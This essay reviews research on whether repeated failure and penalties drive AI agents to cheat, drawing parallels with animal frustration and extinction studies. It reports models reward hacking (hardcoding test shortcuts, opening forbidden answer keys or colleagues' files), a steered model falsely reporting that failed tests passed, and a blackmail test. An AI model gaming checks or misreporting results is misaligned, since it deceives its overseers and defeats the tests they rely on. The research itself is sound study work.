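The inference is strongest where training compares attempts with one another. Suppose honest failures lose 0.2 on average for stalled steps, and cheats come early enough to avoid that penalty. Training then reinforces cheating whenever it is worth more than −0.2, instead of more than 0. The penalty needed to discourage cheating rises from 1.11 to 1.33 if a detector catches 90% of cheats, and from 2 to 2.4 if it catches half. A designer who adds a penalty for stalling without raising the one for cheating could make a safe training run unsafe.

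The nearest experimental evidence doesn't support the inference that penalties push agents toward loopholes, though it comes from prompting models, not training them. Roth and colleagues gave each of five models three kinds of prompt: an instruction simply to win, a threat of punishment for losing, and a threat of replacement for failing. The threats made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under them. However, the threats were for losing, not for wasting steps, and the models had never undergone the threatened punishment.

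CheatBench has something closer to a penalty for each attempt. In its photo-location, jigsaw and drawing contests, the prompt warned that the number of submissions would count towards the final ranking. In its number-puzzle interviews, the prompt said that unused checks earned no credit. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of the drawing contests and 43% of the interviews, which fits the inference that agents under penalty turn to loopholes. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern, cheating in 0% of the drawing contests and 100% of the interviews. The tasks differ in so many other ways that neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

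The training environment in *HACKTRACE* would suit a direct test, because the model gets three turns at each problem. Trainers could penalize it for resubmitting code that fails the same tests as before, vary the size of the penalty, and record when cheating first appears and how fast it spreads. If the inference is right, cheating should spread faster as the penalty grows. If the penalty mainly leads the model to try different solutions, cheating might spread more slowly, because the model would also earn reward from honest solutions.

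## What animals do when an expected reward stops coming

The arguments so far are about what an agent's options are worth, but experiments on animals show that an agent's history also affects how long it persists. Two rats at the same empty food tray have equally little to gain from another try, yet one may keep trying far longer because its earlier efforts often went unrewarded. Most of these experiments only withhold a reward and don't impose a penalty. A few add a shock or take away progress already earned, but none penalizes an animal just for its unproductive steps.

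### Unreliable reward makes behaviour last

In a classic experiment published in 1939, Lloyd Humphreys trained people to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air. One group got the puff on all 96 training trials, and another got it on a random half of them. Both groups learned to blink about equally well, but when the puffs stopped, the group that had received them on only half the trials kept blinking longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. "Reinforcement" means anything that strengthens a response, including a puff of air, but most later work used food.

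The standard apparatus became the runway, an alley with a start box at one end and food at the other. *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* describes a typical procedure. Each rat waits in the start box for ten seconds, then the doors open and it runs to the goal. It makes two runs a day, five or six minutes apart, for ten days, and finds food on about half the runs. Then the food stops for good. Rats with this training usually keep running longer than rats that found food every time.

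The effect appears in many species, but sparse reward can produce it only in animals that stay long enough to be trained, so the animals that reach the test may be a select group. *An Assessment of Fixed Interval Timing in Free-Flying Honey Bees* compared bees rewarded for every response with bees that had to wait 15 or 30 seconds before a response produced a reward. The bees that had waited responded more during extinction. But no bee on a 60- or 120-second wait completed the 20 training sessions, and the bees that dropped out never took the extinction test.

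In *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD*, Van der Oord and Tripp (2020) point out that these programmes teach parents and teachers to reward good behaviour as continuously as they can. Adults can't keep that up in daily life, so the rewards become less frequent or stop when the programme ends, and the children's gains tend to fade.

### The first minutes without a reward

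An animal may try harder before it gives up. Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel showed this in 1952 with two runways joined end to end. Rats ran the first alley to a box of food, then the second to another. Once they had learned the route, the researchers left the first box empty on half the trials. The rats ran the second alley faster after finding the first box empty than after eating there.

Amsel attributed the extra speed to frustration. Another possible explanation was that rats slow down just after eating. Allan Wagner tested this in 1959 by adding rats that had never found food in the first box. These rats hadn't just eaten either, but they ran the second alley more slowly than rats that had expected food and didn't get it.

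In rats, frustration after a missed reward seems to speed up responding, and eating a reward seems to slow it. Green and colleagues describe a version of the experiment with two periods of lever pressing in place of the alleys. When the periods were 2 seconds apart, rats pressed faster after a missed reward than after a reward. When the gap was extended to as long as 20 seconds, the difference disappeared, partly because rats pressed more slowly after a missed reward and partly because they pressed faster after eating. Pigeons have shown only the slowdown after eating. According to *Avian Emotions*, a longer gap removed the difference by increasing pecking after both outcomes, and no experiment in birds has shown a speed-up that only frustration can explain.

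A related effect, which clinicians call the extinction burst, is a temporary increase in a behaviour just after its reward stops. A child whose tantrums no longer bring attention may scream louder at first. These bursts are less common than their reputation suggests. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) reports a burst in 24% of 113 data sets from applied research. The figure was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when clinicians combined it with another.

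The count also depends on which part of a session researchers examine. A burst in a pigeon's pecking during the first minute may not show up in its rate over the whole session. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* measured how hard people pressed a button, and examined only the first minute because earlier work had found that bursts of force were less likely after 30 seconds. Three of ten participants in its comparison groups also pressed hard at the start of ordinary rewarded sessions, so a hard press at the start of extinction may not be a reaction to losing the reward.

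A burst can occur without frustration. Suppose a rat spends 15 seconds of every minute collecting and eating pellets and presses a lever once a second for the rest, making 45 presses a minute. When the pellets stop, it can press for the whole minute and makes 60 presses. Its pressing rate rises by a third with no change in vigour, then falls as the rat learns that pressing no longer produces food.

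Behaviour also becomes more varied. In a 1951 experiment by James Antonitis, rats earned food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot half a metre long. They settled on favourite spots while the food lasted and poked more widely along the slot when it stopped. *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* found that mice spaced a previously reinforced movement less evenly once reinforcement stopped, over timescales that differed between mice.

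Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) rewarded rats for particular sequences of responses and then stopped the rewards. The rats produced rare sequences more often than before, but the sequences they had used most were still the most common. The rats therefore mostly repeated what used to work and occasionally tried something unusual. This helps if a new solution is similar to the old one, but probably not much otherwise.

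Some of the extra activity is aggression. Green and colleagues describe pigeons that attacked a nearby bird, live or stuffed, when pecking a key stopped producing food. They attacked less when they had free access to food. Wild squirrels flagged their tails and bit a familiar food box when they found it empty or locked, though biting the locked box may have been an attempt to open it. Losing an expected reward can also reduce aggression. Dominant male rats became less aggressive towards a familiar rival after a session in which water replaced their usual sugar solution.

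### How many misses show that the reward has gone?

One explanation of the partial reinforcement extinction effect, called the discrimination account, is that animals that were rewarded only some of the time take longer to notice that the rewards have stopped.

Suppose an animal decides that the reward has gone, and stops trying, once its run of misses would have had a probability of 0.01 or less during training. If 90% of attempts were rewarded in training, each miss had a probability of 0.1, so the animal stops after two misses in a row (0.1² = 0.01). If only 10% were rewarded, each miss had a probability of 0.9, so it stops after 44 in a row (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097).

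| Attempts rewarded in training | Misses before the animal stops | Probability of that run by luck | Rewards it would have expected in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.0100 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.0078 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 44 | 0.0097 | 4.4 |

The animal on 10% reward makes 22 times as many attempts as the one on 90%, but it misses only about two and a half times as many expected rewards. Some versions of the account focus on the number of missed rewards, shown in the last column. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) reviews several explanations, including one in which animals stop after missing a certain number of expected rewards, which takes more attempts when rewards are rare. On that view, the more persistent animal is waiting for the same amount of evidence as the one that quits sooner.

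According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, the animal has to infer whether it is still in training or in a new situation, and partial reward makes the two look alike. A simulated learner that distinguished them by the time since its last reward also showed the effect.

If time determines how quickly animals stop responding, partial reward should not slow extinction when it delivers food at the same rate as continuous reward. A 10-second cue that brings food half the time and a 20-second cue that always brings food both yield an average of one pellet per 20 seconds of cue. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, matched cues in this way for mice, which learned to poke their heads into a food tray. In two experiments, the mice stopped responding to both kinds of cue at similar speeds. An earlier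 experiment with matched rates found slower extinction after partial reward, and the disagreement is unresolved.

The mice had still learned how often each cue brought food. Just after an unrewarded cue ended, when a pellet was due, they poked more if the cue had always brought food than if it had done so half the time.

Two findings from 1962 are hard for the discrimination account to explain. Herbert Jenkins, working with pigeons, and John Theios, working with rats, each inserted a period of continuous reward between partial training and extinction. Under that account, a single missed reward should then have clearly signaled a change, yet the animals previously trained on partial reward still persisted longer. A defender can reply that these animals had experienced both conditions and took the missed rewards as a return to partial reward.

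Green and colleagues describe rats that first learned a response rewarded only some of the time, then learned another rewarded every time, in a different apparatus and a different motivational state. When the reward for the second response stopped, these rats persisted longer than rats without the earlier training with partial reward. They had never missed a reward in the second apparatus before then, so a poor memory of how often they had been rewarded there can't explain their persistence.

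### Learning that failure comes before success

Amsel developed frustration theory to explain this kind of lasting change. A rat that has found food in a runway comes to expect it, and an empty goal box then produces frustration. After a few disappointments, the alley itself makes the rat anticipate frustration and hesitate. Under partial reward, however, the rat sometimes runs despite that feeling and finds food, so the feeling gradually becomes a signal to keep going. A rat under continuous reward first feels frustration during extinction. It has had no chance to learn that food can follow the feeling, so the feeling drives it away.

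Pavlov showed that animals can learn to treat an unpleasant event as a signal for food. Dogs that repeatedly received food after a shock to the leg began to salivate at the shock instead of pulling the leg back.

Frustration theory explains the transfer between apparatuses well, because the rat takes the same feeling, with its new meaning, into the new task. Some evidence from the brain also supports the theory. Green and colleagues report that certain dopamine neurons in rats fire more when an expected reward doesn't come. This response occurs about 0.2 seconds after the better-known dopamine neurons fall quiet. When researchers stimulated the connections from the dopamine area during missed rewards, rats kept pursuing the reward even after extinction was complete.

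The drug evidence doesn't settle whether the partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on rats learning to run while frustrated. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, eliminated the effect in a runway, which fits that explanation. But in other experiments that Green and colleagues cite, the drug interfered with rats' memory of a reduced reward, so it may have eliminated the effect by making unrewarded runs harder to remember.

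The main rival is the sequential theory that E. J. Capaldi developed in the 1960s, which relies on memory and needs no emotion. A rat starting a run remembers how the previous run ended. If that run was unrewarded and this one is rewarded, the rat learns to run when it remembers going unrewarded. In extinction every run is unrewarded, so a rat trained this way is in a situation where it has already learned to run.

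The order of successes and failures therefore matters, as well as their number. With R for a rewarded run and N for an unrewarded one, the ten days of training in the runway procedure above went as follows:

RR, RN, NN, RN, NR, NR, RR, NR, RN, NR

On four of the days (the NR days), a success came straight after a miss. If the rats also remembered the previous day's last run, the success at the start of day 4 followed three misses in a row, one on day 2 and two on day 3. Reversing the order on each of the NR days would have kept the number of rewards the same but removed every case of a miss followed by a success on the same day.

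Capaldi, Hart and Stanley tested this idea in 1963 by feeding rats outside the runway between an unrewarded run and the next rewarded one. The food was meant to replace the memory of the unrewarded run, and these rats did persist less in extinction. Giving the same extra food at other points in the sequence didn't have this effect. Other experiments found the partial reinforcement extinction effect after only a few training trials, which leaves little time for the slow emotional learning in Amsel's theory.

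Results from birds are also hard for frustration theory to explain. If losing a large reward is more frustrating than losing a small one, large rewards should lead to faster extinction, and in rats they do. *Avian Emotions* describes the opposite in pigeons and in Japanese quail, where males that had run to a box holding eight females kept running for longer than males that had run to a single female. Pigeons still show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, so the effect can evidently arise without frustration, though frustration may contribute to it in rats.

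The two theories agree that failure makes an animal persistent only if the animal continues and then succeeds. Both have trouble explaining the results of Sanderson and colleagues, whose mice experienced misses followed by successes but gained no persistence once the reward rates were equal.

### When one animal learns both schedules

Most of the evidence comes from comparing a group given partial reward with a separate group given continuous reward. When the same animal learns both, with a different signal for each, the result sometimes reverses, and the continuously rewarded behaviour lasts longer. Lowe and colleagues quote a description of this conflict as "the outstanding difficulty" for theories of the effect.

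Behavioural momentum theory compares the rate of a behaviour to the velocity of a moving object, and the rate of reward in that situation to the object's mass. More frequent rewards make the behaviour harder to stop, even if the rewards don't depend on it. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains, the theory implies that free rewards can make an animal respond less often and still make the response more persistent.

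*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives an equation for what happens after reward stops. If the animal has no other source of reward, it becomes

Bₜ/B₀ = 10^(−t(c + dr)/√r)

where B₀ is the response rate before extinction, Bₜ is the rate after t sessions of it, and r is the number of rewards per hour during training. The constant c represents the effect of breaking the link between response and reward, and dr represents the animal's noticing that the rewards have gone. The √r underneath is the mass.

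With the often-used values c = 1 and d = 0.001, the equation predicts that after five sessions without reward, an animal trained at 60 rewards per hour will respond at 21% of its original rate, and one trained at 240 per hour will respond at 40%. More frequent rewards in training make behaviour last longer up to r = c/d, or 1,000 rewards per hour. Above that rate, the loss of reward is so obvious that more frequent rewards make behaviour stop sooner. The equation can therefore produce the ordinary partial reinforcement extinction effect, but only at very high reward rates. The runway rats could earn two rewards in about six minutes, or roughly 20 per hour, and at that rate the equation predicts the wrong result.

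Recent work with people also goes against a practical recommendation from the theory, to thin out rewards before stopping them so that the behaviour has less mass. Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026), in *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, describe an earlier trial with 69 adults with disabilities, nearly all of whom rolled dice to earn snacks or music. Once rewards stopped, participants kept rolling longer if they had received only one reward just beforehand than if they had nearly had their fill, and thin schedules amplified this difference. No condition eliminated extinction bursts.

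Lambert and colleagues then tested in 90 adults whether the value of the reward predicts persistence. They measured value by raising the number of dice rolls required to earn the reward until each person stopped working for it. People who had kept working at higher requirements did persist more in extinction, but the relationship was too weak to guide treatment.

The conflicting results from animals and people that learned two schedules may depend on what counts as persisting. Lowe and colleagues compared two similar experiments. In one, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard either a clicker or a tone. One sound signalled that ten presses on the left lever always brought food, and the other that ten presses on the right lever brought food half the time (the details varied from rat to rat). Once the food stopped, the rats kept choosing the correct lever for longer after the partial-reward sound.

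In the other experiment, by Svartdal, people saw one of two colours and then a sequence of button presses, and had to respond with the opposite sequence. The reward was the word "correct", which appeared more reliably with one colour than the other, though both colours called for the same response. Here people persisted longer with the colour that had been rewarded more reliably.

In Lowe and colleagues' computer model, a learner comes to expect a miss after the partial-reward signal and links that expectation to the response it makes there. Once all rewards stop, it expects misses after every signal. This expectation made the rats more likely to press the partial-reward lever after both sounds, so they made more errors after the continuous-reward sound. The people had only one rewarded response, so they had no other to switch to. If the model is right, the rats were partly switching levers,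 and scoring only correct choices made this look like giving up.

### Adding punishment to missing rewards

In 1938, B. F. Skinner stopped rewarding rats for pressing a lever and, for the first few minutes of this extinction period, had the lever slap their paws when they pressed it. The rats pressed less while the slaps lasted, but by the end of the second day they had pressed as many times in total as rats that had never been slapped.

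William Estes followed this up with electric shocks in *An Experimental Study of Punishment* (1944). Mild shocks early in extinction temporarily reduced pressing but hardly changed the total number of presses the rats made before stopping. Stronger or longer punishment suppressed pressing for longer. Shocks that came regardless of what the rat was doing worked about as well as shocks for pressing, which suggested to Estes that punishment made the rats generally fearful without weakening the habit itself. While fear keeps a rat from pressing, it can't learn that pressing no longer brings food.

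Severe punishment can have a lasting effect. In 1967, Erling Boe and Russell Church gave rats shocks of different strengths for a short period during extinction. After the strongest shocks, the rats never made up the presses they had missed. Shocks for pressing also suppressed pressing more than shocks at other times did, contrary to what Estes had found.

All these rats were punished only after the reward had ended. Punishment during training, when success is still possible, can have the opposite effect. In 1964, Robert Brown and Allan Wagner trained three groups of rats in a runway. One group always found food, another found it on half its runs, and the third always found food but also received a shock on half its runs, which grew stronger as training went on. Brown and Wagner then stopped the food for some rats and gave the others food with a shock on every run.

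The rats used to some runs without food persisted best when the food stopped, and the rats used to shocks persisted best when every run brought one. Each kind of training also helped somewhat in the other test. Rats used to shocks persisted more without food than rats that had only known success, and rats used to runs without food persisted more against shocks. This is perhaps the best evidence from animals that penalties can train persistence, but the shocks began mild and the rats found food on every shocked run. An agent that receives penalties and rarely succeeds would not get this training.

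A more recent experiment took away progress instead of giving shocks. In *Individual Differences in Frustrative Nonreward Behavior for Sucrose in Rats* (Vasquez, Shah and colleagues, 2021), rats pressed a lever 20 times for a sugar pellet, while lights went out one by one to show how close they were. On some trials, the 18th press set the count back from 17 to 10, and the rat had to make up the lost presses.

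| Condition | When the rat lost points | Presses needed on those trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 20 |
| Low | Once, on every other trial | 27 |
| Medium | Twice, on every other trial | 34 |
| High | Three times, on every trial | 41 |
| Extreme | 26 times, on every trial | 202 |

Vasquez and colleagues interpreted longer presses as a sign of frustration. Rats that lengthened their presses most in the low, medium and high conditions later gave up sooner when they had to work harder and harder for the drug fentanyl. Reactions in the extreme condition didn't predict this. The link is tentative because the study had only 14 rats and didn't correct for its many comparisons. The rats also lost points while making steady progress and could do nothing to prevent it, so the losses weren't a penalty for stalling.

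### When nothing the animal does helps

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier studied the effects of inescapable punishment on dogs. One group received shocks that they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group received shocks of the same length but could not control them, and a third group received none. The next day, the researchers put all the dogs in a box where they could escape shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had controlled their shocks failed that often.

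Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned their actions made no difference, and the effect became known as learned helplessness. The first two groups had received equal shocks, so the shocks alone couldn't explain the passivity.

Half a century later, in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. Passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, whereas animals have to learn that they have control. Unpleasant events that go on for long enough activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, and this suppresses attempts to escape. Circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect control and inhibit those cells. When researchers blocked the circuits, rats that could stop the shocks became as passive as rats that couldn't. Activating the circuits during inescapable shock protected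 rats from passivity.

Rats that have once been able to stop a shock are less likely to become passive after later shocks that they can't stop. Similarly, with partial reward, the effect of earlier success after failure carries over to a new task. In the revised theory, early successes matter more, because an animal that hasn't had them can become passive without learning anything.

An agent can escape a no-progress penalty by making progress, but a beginner that doesn't yet know how may be more like the dogs in learned helplessness experiments that couldn't stop the shocks.

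Animals can also become passive when their actions have no effect, even without pain. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, held larval zebrafish in place in front of a moving picture. Normally the picture shifted when a fish tried to swim, as if the fish were moving forward. When the researchers stopped the picture from responding, the fish first swam more vigorously, then stopped trying for a while before starting again.

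The team found that neurons that release noradrenaline respond when a swimming effort fails to move the scene. Their signals build up in glia, cells that scientists long regarded mainly as support for neurons. Once the total is high enough, the glia trigger a circuit that stops swimming. Disabling the glia made the fish keep struggling, and stimulating them made the fish give up even when swimming worked. The fish therefore stop in response to accumulated failure, not just from exhaustion.

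### Effort rises, then falls

The zebrafish show in a few seconds the same pattern that many of the slower experiments show over minutes or days. In *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern as biphasic, meaning that a little frustration increases motivation and a lot reduces it. They consider this the best-supported part of their argument. They also propose that the second phase fails in some people with addictions, but there is little direct clinical evidence for this so far.

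Green and colleagues describe a more detailed sequence from the literature on stress. An animal first puts more effort into the old behaviour, then looks for another way to get the reward, and then either stops or pursues a different goal. People show the early rise in effort too. When their buttons stopped working, they pressed harder the closer they were to a reward and the more effort they had already spent. Adolescents with depression repeated their presses less than others did, which suggests that the first phase can be missing.

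After a reward shrinks, animals can respond less to it than animals that have only ever received the smaller reward. Rats that had drunk a 32% sugar solution for ten sessions and then received a 4% solution drank less of it than rats that had only ever had the 4% solution. They recovered over the following sessions. In another experiment, one lever signalled 12 pellets and another signalled 2. When the better lever dropped to 2 pellets as well, rats came to prefer the one that had always given 2. They were still interested in food but had lost interest in the lever whose reward had shrunk, so an observer who watched only that lever would have recorded quitting.

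When food stops for the first time, rats that have learned to press a lever that signals food usually press it more. Green and colleagues report that partial reward during training eliminated this early surge, even though it generally makes behaviour last longer after rewards stop. The animals that react most strongly to the first missing reward may be those that had come to rely on it, and they often stop sooner.

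## Whether mounting failure causes models to cheat

In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's protein designs after the checker had rejected seven of its own. The rejections may have mattered only as evidence that it was unlikely to succeed honestly. The robot in the decision model cheats after enough failures for this reason, because each failure lowers its estimate of the odds. But failures might also make a model more inclined to use a loophole than the evidence warrants, much as a missed reward makes a rat run faster.

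The difference matters for penalty design. If failures are only evidence, a penalty affects cheating by changing the value of each option, which the decision model covers. But if failures also push the agent toward cheating, training with a penalty might strengthen or weaken that push, and the decision model leaves this effect out.

### Rejecting a model's answers

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B up to seven times or gave it the same number of neutral replies. The model then had a chance to open a forbidden answer key, claim success on an impossible puzzle, agree with a false claim or quit. The researchers count quitting as misbehaviour, though it may be the honest choice on an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections. Almost all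 of the increase came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often after rejections.

The researchers chose which conversations contained rejections, so it's fairly clear that the rejections caused the increase, though less clear how. In one case the model wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" before turning to the key, but an agent that treated rejections purely as evidence could write the same. The robot with a uniform prior, for example, lowers its estimated chance of success from 1/2 to 1/9 after seven failures.

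Telling a model that it has failed seems to affect cheating less than rejecting its work does. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 short coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They predicted in advance that agents would cheat more under pressure, either from repeated failure or from a threat of shutdown. The effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes overall, which left little room for an increase, but two Claude models never cheated in any condition. Agents in every condition could run the tests and see them fail, so the comparison may understate the effect of failure.

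Ozer and Nti ran another 280 episodes, half of them in the repeated-failure condition, with an added sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests. No agent cheated. On these tasks, one clear instruction was enough to prevent any cheating that repeated failure might otherwise have caused.

The timing of cheats is also hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of earlier games and a solution file hidden on the computer. The models often played several games before their first hack. Mounting failure could explain the delay, but so could the time a model needs to find the file. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. A new game starts with no failures of its own, so the later hacks look more like using a known shortcut than responding to pressure.

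### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Researchers can separate the two explanations using the model's activations, the list of numbers each layer produces for every word or part of a word. To find a direction for an idea, they average the activations on texts that contain the idea and subtract the average on texts that don't.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per word. If stories about failing work averaged (5, 4) and stories about successful work averaged (1, 1), the difference would be (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the direction scaled to a length of 1 is (0.8, 0.6). A new word with activations (8, −6) would have a reading along that direction of 0.8 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 2.8. The length of (8, −6) is 10, so the reading is 28% of that length.

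Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. At a dose of −0.25, the researchers would subtract 2.5, a quarter of the total length, along the direction. That removes (2, 1.5), leaves (6, −7.5) and lowers the reading to 0.3. From readings alone, researchers can tell only that a pattern accompanies cheating. If changing the pattern changes how often the model cheats, and a random change of similar size doesn't, the pattern probably helps to cause the cheating.

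For convenience, researchers name these directions after emotions or situations. The directions are patterns of numbers, and none of the experiments tests whether a model feels anything.

### "Desperate" activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotion words. To find them, the researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then recorded its activations as it read the stories. The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional language. As the dose of Tylenol a user claimed to have taken increased, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

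In one coding task, the model had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" reading was low during its first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The reading fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

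Steering experiments suggest that the "desperate" pattern influences whether the model cheats. Across similar tasks, adding this pattern increased cheating, while adding the "calm" pattern reduced it. Jhaveri and colleagues, citing the full paper, report that desperation steering raised the cheating rate from 5% to 70%.

Anthropic also found that the emotion patterns are mostly local: they reflect what matters for the words the model is about to write and don't persistently track the model's own state. When the model writes a story, for example, the patterns follow the character's emotions. If a "desperate" reading climbs over ten attempts, the model may therefore be computing it afresh each time from the record of failures in its context, rather than carrying a mood from one attempt to the next.

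Unpleasant emotions also don't all have the same effect. In a separate blackmail test on an earlier version of the model, reducing the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common.

Desperate characters in stories may lie, steal or cut corners, so adding a direction built from those stories could also bring in an association with breaking rules. A better test of the effect of failure would build the direction from stories about failure in which nobody cheats.

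### Work that is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B each write stories about 50 tasks, from merging code to tuning a piano. In one set of stories the work advanced, while in the other attempts failed, old problems came back and the amount of work left kept growing. They told the models never to say how the work was going or describe emotions. They called the difference between the two sets "task badness".

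The check used a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The reading rose with the number of failures, then levelled off after about ten. Increasing the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

The researchers then compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on impossible coding tasks from ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it didn't. Over the ten turns before a cheat, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activations. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns in the other runs. The gap opened about five turns before the cheat. In 85% of the cheating runs, the reading was higher in the last three turns before the cheat than ten to twenty turns earlier.

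No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which the other runs cheated. The rise within a run was a better predictor, though still a modest one. When a cheating run was compared with a non-cheating run, the cheating run had the larger rise about 77% of the time.

After the cheat, the reading peaked at about 6.5% and then dropped, averaging 0.8% over the last three turns, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. In runs where the model kept failing, it stayed at 5.6%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe cheating as relieving a pressure state. A simpler interpretation is that the direction tracks how the task seems to be going, and the task seems to be going well once the tests pass.

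### Steering Qwen away from cheating and towards it

The evidence-only explanation can account for all of those readings, since repeated failure is good evidence that a task is going badly. The steering results are harder to explain this way.

On one coding task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting the task badness direction lowered the rate to 83% at a dose of −0.125 and 39% at −0.25. On another task, Qwen cheated in 41% of runs without steering, and adding the direction raised the rate to 75% at +0.125 and 87% at +0.25. Scores on general tests of ability stayed roughly the same within this range of doses.

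The researchers also subtracted other directions on the first task, all at a strength of −0.25. They split the task badness direction into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a part that doesn't, and tested each separately.

| Direction subtracted | Runs in which Qwen cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard work that is progressing | 77% |
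| Task badness, non-emotional part | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part | 33% |

Subtracting the emotional part of task badness, which resembles a mixture of desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, had the largest effect. Subtracting "task impossibility" had little more effect than subtracting nostalgia, which suggests that failures don't matter only because they show that the task is impossible. This comparison depends on how well each direction captures its label, and a poor direction for impossibility would also have a weak effect.

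Qwen's replies are stronger evidence. With steering at −0.25, in runs where it didn't cheat, 99% of its replies to a rejection still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other. Its stated view of the task had hardly changed, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. When Qwen cheated, it did so at a median of turn 45 without steering and turn 62 at −0.25. In the other runs at −0.25, it kept submitting honest fixes until it hit the submission limit. At +0.25, it noticed the contradiction just as often but abandoned honest fixes sooner.

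An ideal agent that had noticed the contradiction would gain nothing from another honest fix, so a change in the estimated odds of success can't easily explain why Qwen submitted more honest fixes. In this model, on these tasks, something related to failure seems to influence cheating separately from the model's stated judgment of whether it can succeed.

Steering replaced much of the cheating with honest work that could never succeed, but the model still didn't stop and report the contradiction. In a real job, that would waste time and money, though it would leave the tests intact.

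### When a model stops noticing failure

Larger doses nearly eliminated cheating, but for a bad reason. At −0.375, Qwen cheated in 10% of runs, and the share of replies in which it pointed out the contradictory tests fell to 54%. At −0.5, it never cheated, but it pointed out the contradiction in only 10% of replies. In 13 of 20 runs at −0.5, it repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed, sometimes right after a message that it had failed.

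An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this. At the same dose, Qwen solved the possible version of the task in all 20 attempts, and believing that the tests had passed did no harm there. The dose also lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by 5.8 points.

The essay *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* argues that researchers should distinguish a model's ability to register that it is failing from responses that go beyond what the failure warrants, such as refusing harmless requests. An intervention that makes the model's internal states in failing runs resemble those in successful ones may impair this ability as well as reduce the excessive responses.

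Jhaveri and colleagues gave trained and untrained versions of Gemma 3 the same conversations, each containing seven rejections. The training used the model's own correct arithmetic solutions, narrated in a neutral tone, and examples of error correction. It lowered misbehaviour by 16 percentage points, but most of that improvement also appeared after neutral replies, so the training had made the model better behaved in general without making it respond less to rejection.

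Two other kinds of training did reduce the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused. Training the model towards a joyful character reduced it by 12.5 points, and training it on invented documents that presented failed attempts as a normal part of long efforts reduced it by 18.7 points. Both made the model worse at repairing mistakes in its reasoning. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original.

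An agent that doesn't detect its failures has no reason to try another approach, stop or ask for help. Low cheating rates after an intervention are therefore reassuring only if the model can still detect its failures.

### Where the evidence weakens

The clearest results come from Qwen on two coding tasks, and Gemma-4-31B behaved similarly on ImpossibleBench. Gemma cheated in 42% of runs without steering, 56% when a small amount of the task badness direction was added, and 20% when a larger amount was subtracted. Steering with random directions made no significant difference.

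Steering Gemma had no clear effect on cheating in CheatBench. The model had to write a document for a client, and a reviewer that never accepted its work showed it where to find a competitor's version. Gemma copied the competitor in 35% of episodes without steering, 32% with task badness subtracted and 43% with it added, and both differences could be due to chance. In most of the runs where Gemma cheated, it opened the file after at most one rejection, so failures had little time to build up. The instructions also didn't clearly forbid using the file. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only cheats that the model recognises as forbidden. That would explain the result, but they haven't tested it separately.

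GPT-OSS fits the theory less well. It worked on programming problems that could be solved honestly, with access to a forbidden function that returned the answer. Its task-badness reading was high throughout the runs that ended in cheating, but just as high in runs that failed without cheating. Subtracting the task-badness direction lowered the cheating rate from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't raise the rate.

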